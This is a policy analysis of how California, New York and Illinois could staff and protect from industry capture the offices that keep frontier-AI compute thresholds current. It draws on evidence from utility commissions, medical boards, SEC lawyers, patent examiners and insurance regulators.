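The harder problem was the definition. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University, examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. It could not determine how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially assists" a decision, and one that concludes it does not is not required to post an audit. The compute threshold has the same weakness. A missing report could mean that a model took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, or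 that its developer left part of the training out of its count.

### How many people each job takes

Revising the definition and checking compliance take different amounts of work. A rough estimate of the difference assumes eight large frontier developers, five model releases a year from each, and 220 working days a year per employee. The number of days for each task is a guess.

In a yearly review, checking a compute figure for each of the 40 models would take 80 days, at two days each. Tracking training efficiency, chip prices and the largest runs might take 60 days, looking for dangerous models below the threshold another 60, consulting outsiders 60, and writing the report 40. The total is 300 days, or a year's work for 1.4 full-time people. Turning the recommendation into a binding rule might add 150 days of a lawyer's time, 100 days for estimating costs and 100 for answering comments.

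Checking compliance takes much more staff time. For each company, staff might spend 20 days on the yearly safety framework, 40 on four quarterly risk summaries, 25 on five transparency reports, 45 on three incidents and 10 on registration. That is 1,120 days for eight companies. If the state also wanted to test the companies' claims, three engineers might spend five weeks on each of two main models per company, which would add 1,200 days.

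| Work | Days a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review ending in a recommendation | 300 | 1.4 |
| Making a binding rule from it | 350 | 1.6 |
| Reading what developers file | 1,120 | 5.1 |
| Testing their main models | 1,200 | 5.5 |

Even if every figure for the review were doubled, three people could still write the recommendation, and about six could both write it and make the rule. Turnover is a better guide to the minimum staff size than workload. An office with only one person who understands how models are trained will sometimes have nobody who does, because people leave. It therefore needs at least two, plus a lawyer and someone to run the consultation. Four people seems a reasonable minimum for a state that wants to keep the definition current, and DIGIT's plan has room for them.

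California's two posts at the emergency office would provide 440 working days, or 55 for each company, while careful reading might take 140 per company. The staff would probably log reports and follow up the alarming ones. The Department of Technology could do its review with two technical people and some part-time help. The SB 53 requests include no post for the department, but adding these staff would cost little.

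State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second New York bill in late October, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, including ones with no product on sale, so the state would have a second definition to maintain. Those companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training when it judged this necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and two engineers would be a very small staff for making that decision.

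The bill would have state-licensed examiners check the companies' safety claims. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers to do the job "without companies being able to run circles around them". The bill will lapse with the current legislature at the end of December unless its sponsors introduce it again.

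## Industry influence: evidence from utility commissions and medical boards

Without engineers from AI developers, a state has to rely on the compute figures the companies report, but an engineer it hires from one of them would be regulating a former and perhaps future employer. Researchers have studied regulators with this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in electricity, medicine and finance.

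### What counts as capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The best-known account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries want regulation because a state can keep out their competitors and hold up their prices. Stigler thought industries usually get the kind they want, since a few companies with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. As one test, he compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances, the routes on which trucks could compete with them.

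*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people allege capture far more often than they show it. It asks anyone who alleges capture to establish what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended and acted to bring about this shift. It also separates strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good.

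Their standard would be hard to meet for a compute threshold. Suppose DIGIT, New York's new AI office, keeps the threshold at 10^26 for three years while training efficiency improves sixfold a year. Developers may have persuaded the office not to change it, the office may have lacked the staff to do the work, or it may sincerely believe that the threshold should follow the largest training runs. The threshold is the same in each case, so outsiders could distinguish these explanations only from a record of whom the office met and why it made its decision.

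Companies can influence a regulator by bribing an official, which criminal law can deter. An official who hopes to work for a company can also go easy on it without anyone offering anything. An office that depends on companies for its facts will tend to base its decisions on their version of those facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls a related problem "information capture", in which companies bury an agency in more detail than it can read. Officials who work every day with industry people they like and respect can also come to share the industry's outlook. James Kwak describes this as cultural capture in Carpenter and Moss's book, and criminal law does not address it.

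### Electricity prices and elected commissioners

Utility commissions provide some of the best evidence on industry influence because every state has one, their rules differ, and their main decision is a price that anyone can look up.

Fourteen states elected their utility commissioners in 1960, and eleven did by 1997. In most other states, governors appointed them. In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) argue that this difference matters because voters rarely choose a governor based on utility regulation, whereas it is the only issue in an election for utility commissioner. A governor therefore loses few votes by appointing someone the utilities like.

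*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002) compared electricity prices between 1960 and 1997 in states that never changed how they chose utility commissioners, allowing for differences in production costs and other conditions. Households in states with elected commissioners paid about $60 a year less, in 1992 dollars, than those in states with appointed ones. Prices in those states also changed less when costs changed. But they had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, so some of the saving may have come from lower investment. States that elect regulators may also differ from the others in ways the analysis did not capture, and too few states switched methods to settle the question.

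The officials who run the AI offices in California, New York and Illinois all answer to governors, and few people will vote for a governor based on a compute threshold. By Besley and Coate's reasoning, those governors are likely to be receptive to developers.

Voters can still discipline appointed regulators over something they notice. Hauge, Jamison and Prieger (2012), in *Oust the Louse*, found that higher electricity prices led to commissioners being ousted, and that ousting them appeared to lower later prices. They also found limited evidence that most departures were not moves through the revolving door between regulators and the industries they regulate. But voters would have more trouble noticing an outdated AI threshold than high electricity prices, which show up on a monthly bill.

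### Restricting a regulator's next job

Most states restrict what officials may do after they leave government. Because states adopted these laws at different times, *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) could compare electricity prices in states with and without them from 1960 to 1996. If commissioners had been favoring utilities in the hope of being hired by them later, the laws should have lowered prices.

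The estimates show no effect when averaged over all the years after a state passed its law. Year by year, industrial customers paid 5 to 9 percent less in each of the first four years, and then the difference disappeared. Households and commercial customers saw no significant change.

Even the temporary effect may be smaller than it looks. Law and Long estimate that industrial prices in those states were already 3 to 4 percent lower in each of the five years before the law, although none of these differences is statistically significant. Measured from that starting point, prices fell by only about 3 or 4 percent on average.

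Law and Long offer two reasons why the effect faded. Utilities have thin margins, so regulators must eventually let them pass on higher costs. Utilities that can no longer offer jobs may also turn to campaign contributions and lobbying. Van Orden reports in *Power Play* that electric utilities gave $115 million to state candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle. Law and Long add that large industrial customers may have gained because the laws did not stop them from hiring former commissioners, which would mean that some influence moved from utilities to these customers.

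Revolving-door laws also changed who served as a commissioner and for how long. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, 36 percent of whom went to the private sector. Where the law barred commissioners from working on their old cases, they had served about three fewer years (the average was 6.6) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job, though Law and Long warn that the sample is small. An earlier paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with these laws also had less expertise. An AI office with a handful of technical staff could not easily make up for a similar loss of expertise.

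People also move from industry to regulatory commissions. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) quotes a researcher named Heern, who points to studies showing that commissioners who used to work for utilities or fossil fuel companies tend to make more decisions that benefit the industry. Heern also grants that industry experience can give a regulator useful expertise.

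### The Ohio case

Bribery is hard to study statistically because the people involved hide it. The best-documented recent case concerns FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. In 2019 it paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before Governor Mike DeWine appointed Randazzo to chair the state's utility commission. The Ohio Attorney General alleged in a civil complaint that the company had disguised the payment as the buyout of a multiyear contract.

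FirstEnergy admitted in July 2021 that it had paid for official acts that served its interests, including paying millions of dollars to an elected official through a nonprofit group in return for a law on nuclear power. The company agreed to pay $230 million, half to the federal government and half to a program that helps Ohioans pay their utility bills, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*.

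That law, House Bill 6, included a $1 billion bailout of two nuclear plants affiliated with FirstEnergy. The payment to Randazzo was less than half a percent of that sum. Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, is serving 20 years in prison for his part in the scheme, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). Randazzo died in 2024 while facing state and federal charges.

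Prosecutors have had more trouble with two former executives, Charles Jones and Michael Dowling. Their state trial ended in a mistrial in March 2026, after six weeks of evidence and nine days of deliberation. One sticking point was whether Randazzo was a public official at the time of the payment, since DeWine had not yet appointed him. A grand jury indicted them again in June. Both deny wrongdoing, and in July the state's new attorney general expected a retrial that fall, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026).

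FirstEnergy also wanted to avoid a rate review due in 2024, and the commission dropped that requirement in November 2019. A developer with several capable models just under the compute threshold would similarly want to avoid a review, and nobody can easily challenge a decision that an office hasn't made.

A large professional staff did not protect Ohio's utility commission from its own chair, whom FirstEnergy had paid. Leaving decisions to legislators would not have helped, because FirstEnergy paid one of them too. In Illinois, the electric utility ComEd admitted in 2020 that it had arranged jobs and contracts for associates of the speaker of the state House, and agreed to pay $200 million. Illinois legislators will decide whether to act on the state emergency agency's advice about AI.

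### Boards run by the people they license

The law gives industry an unusual degree of influence over licensing boards. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth counted 1,790 of these boards across the country. Statutes require practitioners of the profession to hold a majority of the seats on 1,515 of them, or 85 percent. States chose this design for the expertise, and it spares small boards from hiring specialists at state pay. It also puts practitioners in charge of rules that affect their own incomes.

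It is hard to tell whether industry influence makes medical boards lenient. The consumer group Public Citizen ranks the boards by how many serious disciplinary actions they take, such as suspending or revoking a license. For 2017 to 2019, it calculated a yearly rate of 2.29 actions per 1,000 doctors in Kentucky and 0.29 in the District of Columbia. Differences in doctors' conduct are very unlikely to explain all of this nearly eightfold gap.

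The comparison shows that many boards discipline too few doctors, or at least that boards use very different standards. It doesn't show that doctors on the boards protect their colleagues, because doctors hold most of the seats on both strict and lenient boards. Public Citizen itself lists funding, staffing, the quality of a state's laws and a board's independence from the state medical society among the likely causes. A small jurisdiction's disciplinary rate can also jump when a few cases end in the same year. Carpenter and Moss would probably call this evidence of capture suggestive at best.

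The evidence is stronger when a board acts against its profession's competitors. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. Starting in the 1990s, dentists earned good fees by whitening teeth, but then non-dentists began doing it for less in shops and salons. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

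The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the board because competitors who agree to drive others out of a market ordinarily break antitrust law. The board argued that it was immune as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that when active members of a market control a board that regulates it, the board has immunity only if the state actively supervises the board's actions. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change decisions and may not be active in the market. The supervisor must also actually review the substance of decisions, not just have the power to do so.

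Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was plainly a state agency and that the majority had given courts a question they could not practically answer. He pointed out that industries can capture agencies that have no practitioners on them, and that judges have no good test for when that has happened.

None of the three AI laws gives developers a seat on the body that reviews the definitions, so the ruling doesn't affect those bodies now. The ruling would matter if a state short of engineers set up an expert board, filled most of it with people from AI companies, and let it decide which of their rivals the law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have avoided this by barring board members from having a financial interest in any company they regulated.

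### Lawyers who leave and examiners who leave

Officials who hope for a job in industry could become stricter instead of more lenient, because companies may want to hire people who have proved skillful. Two studies of federal employees reach different results on this, and their settings differ in a way that matters for AI.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 31 percent had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether it referred the case for criminal charges, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

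SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than other SEC lawyers. Moving from the middle of the range of such firms to the top quarter was associated with 28 percent higher damages, and with increases of about 7 percent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were, on average, neither tougher nor softer.

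However, some outcomes were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases that the SEC filed in court, whereas leaving a threshold alone is more like deciding not to bring a case. deHaan and colleagues say that they could not examine which cases the SEC chose to pursue, or how the revolving door affects rulemaking.

Other work on the SEC is less reassuring. The accounting professors Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee found that ties to industry made staff less likely to flag errors in companies' financial statements, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff who leave for industry inconclusive.

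Patent examiners do work closer to judging a compute figure. They are mostly scientists and engineers whom the US Patent and Trademark Office hires straight from university to decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

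Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions on those firms with the same examiner's other decisions, so it can't simply reflect general leniency. The patent office assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they favored.

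Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked for signs that examiners were trying to please firms that might hire them. Examiners were more generous to other firms in the ZIP code where they ended up working, and to firms near their old university. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, so they were probably worse.

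Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires a corrupt agreement. An examiner may prefer not to annoy people who could offer them a job. Supervisors must sign off on each decision, but they are busy and their approval is mostly a formality.

The pay gap between government and industry is wider in AI than in patents. After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a patent lawyer can start at up to $160,000. Base salaries for technical staff at Anthropic are roughly two to four times the average at DIGIT's parent department. AI also has far fewer possible employers, so an engineer at DIGIT would deal with most of the companies that might want to hire them.

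### A few rich companies and one number

Stigler's argument about small groups fits AI well. There are probably fewer than ten large frontier developers, while medicine has about a million licensed doctors and a few powerful associations. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The fund had nearly as much money as all the country's electric utilities gave to state politics in the 2018 cycle.

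Frontier AI companies don't agree about regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that favors AI safety rules. A developer already above the threshold may want the state to lower it so that its rivals have the same duties. In Ohio and North Carolina, nobody with comparable money and inside knowledge opposed the industry. Rivals can make each other's arguments public, though they could still agree on things that suit them all, such as keeping their compute figures secret.

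New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act shows developers influencing a definition, though through politicians. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, which had changed at the urging of AI developers. Legislators won back some stricter terms but lost the training-cost test, which would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenue. Hochul had her own reason to match California, so the episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

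How much room a company has to win a quiet favor depends on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who would notice a lenient one |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | A commission, after a public hearing | Customers, and large industrial users with their own lawyers |
| A doctor's discipline | A board, mostly of doctors | The patient who complained |
| A patent | One examiner, with light review | Rival firms, sometimes years later |
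| The compute threshold | Legislators on an office's advice, or an office by rule | Rival developers and outside researchers |
| Which operations count for one model | Office staff | Almost nobody outside the company |

The threshold is a single public figure that applies to every company, so an office can't change it for just one. A developer that wants special treatment would do better to argue that generating practice answers isn't part of its training run, or that the operations used to train an earlier model don't count toward a new model's total. A junior official might settle such a question by email, using figures the company supplied. The official's position would be much like a patent examiner's, except that cases wouldn't be randomly assigned and much more money would be at stake.

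State officials may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to their careers. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and three other economists studied banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. The federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating about twice as often as the state examiners did. The economists attributed the difference mostly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to their thinner resources. They found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. Several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and California depends heavily on the taxes their staff and investors pay. The state's Department of Technology could recommend a lenient definition out of honest concern for California's economy.

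### Who pays the regulator

The fees that New York and Illinois charge developers are a form of industry assessment, a charge on regulated companies that pays for their regulator. There is little direct evidence on whether such charges make a regulator lenient, partly because so many regulators, including most utility commissions and medical boards, are funded by fees.

The best-known warning comes from banking. Between 2003 and 2008, Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Examiners recorded serious problems with the bank's lending year after year, but the office did little about them before the bank failed in 2008. This dependence was dangerous mainly because a bank could switch regulators by changing its charter, taking its fees with it. A developer can escape New York's charge only by giving up frontier models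 in the state, and it can't withhold payment without a penalty.

New York could still end up depending on one company for most of DIGIT's funding. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost but doesn't specify how to calculate them. If shares were proportional to revenue, and one company had $400 billion in annual revenue while four others had $20 billion each, the largest would pay 83 percent of DIGIT's costs. If shares were equal, each company would pay 20 percent. DIGIT could avoid the problem by adopting equal shares, or a cap, in its first rules.

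Fees can also leave a regulator short of money when the people who pay them lobby over the amount. In 2021 California's medical board asked to raise the fee doctors pay every two years from $783 to about $1,150. The doctors' association objected, and legislators allowed $863. The board had to borrow from another state fund and did not get the full increase until 2023. New York's AI law avoids a fixed fee by charging whatever the work costs, though legislators still approve the department's budget.

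Funding a regulator from general taxes doesn't remove industry influence, because a legislator friendly to the industry can underfund the office without voting on AI. For offices this small, a steady fee on the industry, with no single company paying a dominant share, is probably safer.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking certain jobs, have been studied the most, and the evidence is not very encouraging. The utility studies found a small, temporary gain and a lasting loss of experience. Law and Long mention a report that several state lawyers quit after New York tightened its rules in 1987. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after their states passed such laws. Tabakovic and Wollmann found the strongest evidence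 of harm, but they warn that it doesn't by itself justify a ban, because a ban could drive away talented people and the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder.

Existing state laws might not stop regulators from leaving to work for the companies they regulate. New York bars former employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, but this would not stop a DIGIT engineer from immediately joining a developer's training team. Illinois can bar an official for a year from working for a company that the official made a regulatory decision about, but a recommendation to the legislature may not count as such a decision.

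A small office could get some of the benefit at a lower cost by restricting what people work on. Kubic and Toynbee's research suggests a cooling-off period that bars newly hired regulators from reviewing their old employer. An official who starts talking to a company about a job should also stop handling its filings. Two engineers could cover each other's former employers only if they came from different laboratories. The office would also have to deal with shares in a former employer, which can be worth many years of state pay and are hard to sell if the company isn't listed.

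Giving public reasons makes influence easier to detect but does little to prevent it. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change them in the direction business commenters wanted, and much less in response to other commenters. California's privacy agency also narrowed its definition of automated decisions after companies commented. Public reasons do help answer the question Carpenter and Moss pose, since a critic who can see the submissions, meetings and efficiency estimates behind a recommendation can check whether it follows from them.

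A lone outsider on a board probably changes little. North Carolina's eight-member dental board had one consumer member. Outsiders have more influence when representing the public is their job and they have their own budget. Many states fund a consumer advocate, an official whose lawyers argue against utilities in rate cases. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that commissions allowed utilities lower returns in states with an advocate. No AI law creates anything similar. A public advocate with access to developers' compute figures could argue every year for a lower threshold, so that the regulator would hear from someone other than the companies.

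An automatic yearly cut in the threshold would also guard against industry influence, if the office could set a different figure only by publishing evidence for it. A company could no longer benefit from the office's failure to review the threshold. It would have to persuade the office to act publicly, and its rivals and critics could respond.

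## Whether outside expertise can fill the gap

An office of four people will always know less about training AI models than the companies it regulates. It can make up some of the difference with help from auditors, other states' regulators, federal agencies, universities and consultants. How far it can rely on them depends on who pays them, who sees the developers' confidential data, and whether the office still has someone who can tell good advice from bad.

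### Auditors the developer pays

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from California's SB 53 and from New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes an early version of the New York bill that would have required developers to hire auditors and send their reports to the attorney general every year.

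From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The Illinois General Assembly set these conditions:

- The auditor must have shown that it can do the work, including by having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
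- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.
- The report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method, and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it.

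The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm. For individual staff, the Act requires only disclosure, so an engineer who still holds shares in the developer could apparently work on the audit if the report disclosed the shares.

To confirm that a developer published a transparency report for every new frontier model, an auditor has to know which models used more than 10^26 operations. For a model near the threshold, the auditor has to check the training records. The auditor could therefore become the first outsider with a legal right to see the operation count that the definition depends on.

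Illinois may not see a developer's training compute. The developer sends the state agency a redacted copy of its report and may remove trade secrets, and the agency's right to request the report is subject to the same redactions. The disclosure statement that each developer files must contain "all the information required by the Agency", so the agency could add a line for training compute there. A developer might argue, however, that the Act's own list of contents is complete.

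An audit also can't catch a company that wrongly decides it has no frontier model, since that company never hires an auditor.

It isn't clear who would do the work. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They were opposing an auditing bill, but they were right that the field has no settled procedures and few qualified people. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent of those standards.

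Nonprofit evaluators such as METR know the technology, but METR has declined payment from developers for its evaluations in the past. Large accounting firms know how to examine a company's controls and could qualify in Illinois by contracting with AI specialists. If each audit took six people ten weeks, eight developers would need about 2,400 working days a year, or 11 full-time staff. That is a small number, but developers, states and evaluators all want to hire the same people.

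Auditors also need time. Ben Snyder of Encode AI told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had only a few days and limited access to company information. Illinois gives auditors a right to the materials but sets no minimum time for reviewing them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers run a trial audit before the audit duty begins, which would also help auditors learn.

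The best evidence on auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

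The researchers chose the auditors for a random half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois has banned payment that depends on results, but it still lets developers choose their auditors and replace them the next year.

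The state could fix this by choosing the auditors itself and adding their cost to the fee it already charges developers. In a framework reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggests a similar arrangement, with licensed evaluators paid from government or pooled funds. The framework would also forbid evaluators to disclose a model's "architecture, cost, or size", so a state that adopted it would need an exception allowing them to report training compute to the regulator in confidence.

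### California's private verifiers

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a more ambitious attempt to use private experts. The bill would originally have let the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. The developer of a certified product would have had a defense against almost any lawsuit over injury or property damage, unless it had acted intentionally.

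Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for government agencies, and that independent experts could keep safety standards current while still answering to officials. That is the case for outside expertise in general, and it applies to definitions as well. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) sets out the objections:

- Certifiers would compete for the developers' business, so they would have a reason to lower their standards. The committee's staff warned of a race to the bottom.
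- A certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for dangers.
- The attorney general had to designate at least one organization, could not modify its plan, and would rely on the organization's own audit of its independence.
- The California Chamber of Commerce said that the state body approving certifiers should have technical expertise, and that the attorney general's office did not.
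- Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier, and thought only a handful of organizations could qualify.

The objection about the attorney general's office matters most for a small regulator. A state that hands technical work to a private body still needs expertise, because somebody in government has to decide which private body is competent.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how legislators rewrote the bill.

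| Version | Who approves the private experts | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defense against nearly all injury and damage claims |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general, under new conflict-of-interest rules | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut |
| June 2026 | A new seven-member commission | A way to show that it exceeds the legal minimum |
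| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court may consider but need not follow |

The commission would have written and regularly revised the safety standards itself. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other use of AI. TechNet, a trade association, objected that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes, which could conflict with California's. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the commission, arguing that technical requirements written into statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation".

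Legislators removed the commission in the final weeks, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the result a voluntary framework. The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire these organizations, which may charge them market rates but may not let the fee depend on the findings.

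The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires each organization to send the state a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. It does not require organizations to report their findings about any model to the state. The law could therefore create a pool of qualified experts without giving officials the data they need to review a compute threshold.

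The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. These groups may be more useful for updating the definitions. The Department of Technology is part of the same agency, so it could easily ask them its own questions. Engineers from rival companies can correct one another, though they might all prefer a simple, high threshold.

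Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Starting in 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law in California must register with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Newsom's September executive order moved the agency's deadlines under both laws into 2027.

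Vetting auditors also costs money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that running the registry in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is 8 to 16 times the $618,000 proposed for the two posts that would handle developers' reports under SB 53, though the registry covers auditors of every kind of AI.

### Sharing the work among states

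Insurance regulators have shared a technical formula for more than thirty years. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a private nonprofit whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It has several hundred staff but no power of its own over insurers.

Until the early 1990s, states generally required an insurer to hold a fixed dollar amount of capital, which took little account of its size or the risks it ran. Several large insurers then failed, and some members of Congress wanted to replace state regulation with federal. The NAIC responded with a formula called risk-based capital, which sets a different minimum for each company. Regulators keep it current like this:

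1. A regulator, insurer or trade group proposes a change to a working group of state regulators, often with advice from the American Academy of Actuaries.
2. NAIC staff estimate how the change would affect companies, using data that insurers already file.
3. The working group publishes the proposal, takes comments and votes. Its parent committees and the full membership then vote too.
4. The NAIC puts the new version into its yearly instructions, and insurers use them in their next annual reports.
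5. Many state statutes define the formula as the NAIC's instructions, including later amendments, so the change takes legal effect without a vote in the legislature.

If the formula gives an insurer with $90 million in capital a control level of $50 million, its ratio is 180 percent. Because that is below 200 percent, the insurer must give its regulator a plan for improving its finances. If the NAIC then revises the formula and the control level rises to $65 million, the ratio falls to 138 percent. That is below 150 percent, so the regulator must examine the insurer and can order it to make changes. The revision changes the insurer's legal position even though its capital is the same, much as a new compute threshold would change a developer's.

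The arrangement gives a small state a formula that its own staff could not maintain, and gives companies one formula instead of fifty. Insurers fund much of it through the fees they pay to file data with the NAIC. State laws keep the companies' capital reports confidential but let regulators share them with the NAIC. The NAIC also accredits state insurance departments, and accreditation requires a state to have a capital law similar to the NAIC's model.

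Critics object that voters can't hold the NAIC accountable. Because it is a private body, public-records laws generally don't apply to it. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz has argued that its power to change state law automatically is unconstitutional in many states, for the same reasons that limit how a state may adopt an outside standard.

A 2009 change that few people outside the insurance industry would have noticed shows how much can depend on such a body. The NAIC stopped using credit ratings to judge the risk of insurers' mortgage bonds and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses instead. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp calculated that in 2012 insurers had to hold about $3.7 billion in capital against these bonds, compared with about $19 billion under the old rules. They thought the loss estimates were informative, and attributed the drop mainly to how the new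 rules turned those estimates into capital requirements.

For AI, three states could set up a much smaller version. If a yearly review takes about 300 working days, three separate reviews take 900, so sharing one would save 600 days, the work of fewer than three full-time employees. The larger benefit would be a team of several engineers, which could lose one without losing most of its knowledge. The states could split the cost, and New York and Illinois could recover their shares from developers.

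The shared team could only recommend a number, because California's and Illinois's agencies have no power to adopt one by rule. Even so, legislators in three states would receive the same advice and evidence at the same time, and would be less likely to adopt different definitions. The Illinois agency could use that advice for its first report, due in 2029, without hiring its own specialists.

Sharing data is a smaller step. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed in September that states exchange developers' confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. He was concerned about models that laboratories use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public ones. DIGIT is well placed to try this because it belongs to a financial regulator. Using an existing platform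 should cost little, though each state would still need someone who understands the reports.

New York might be able to share more information with Illinois than it received in return. In Illinois, only staff with a specific need to know may see developers' reports on internal use. The Illinois Act lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which seems to mean Illinois agencies.

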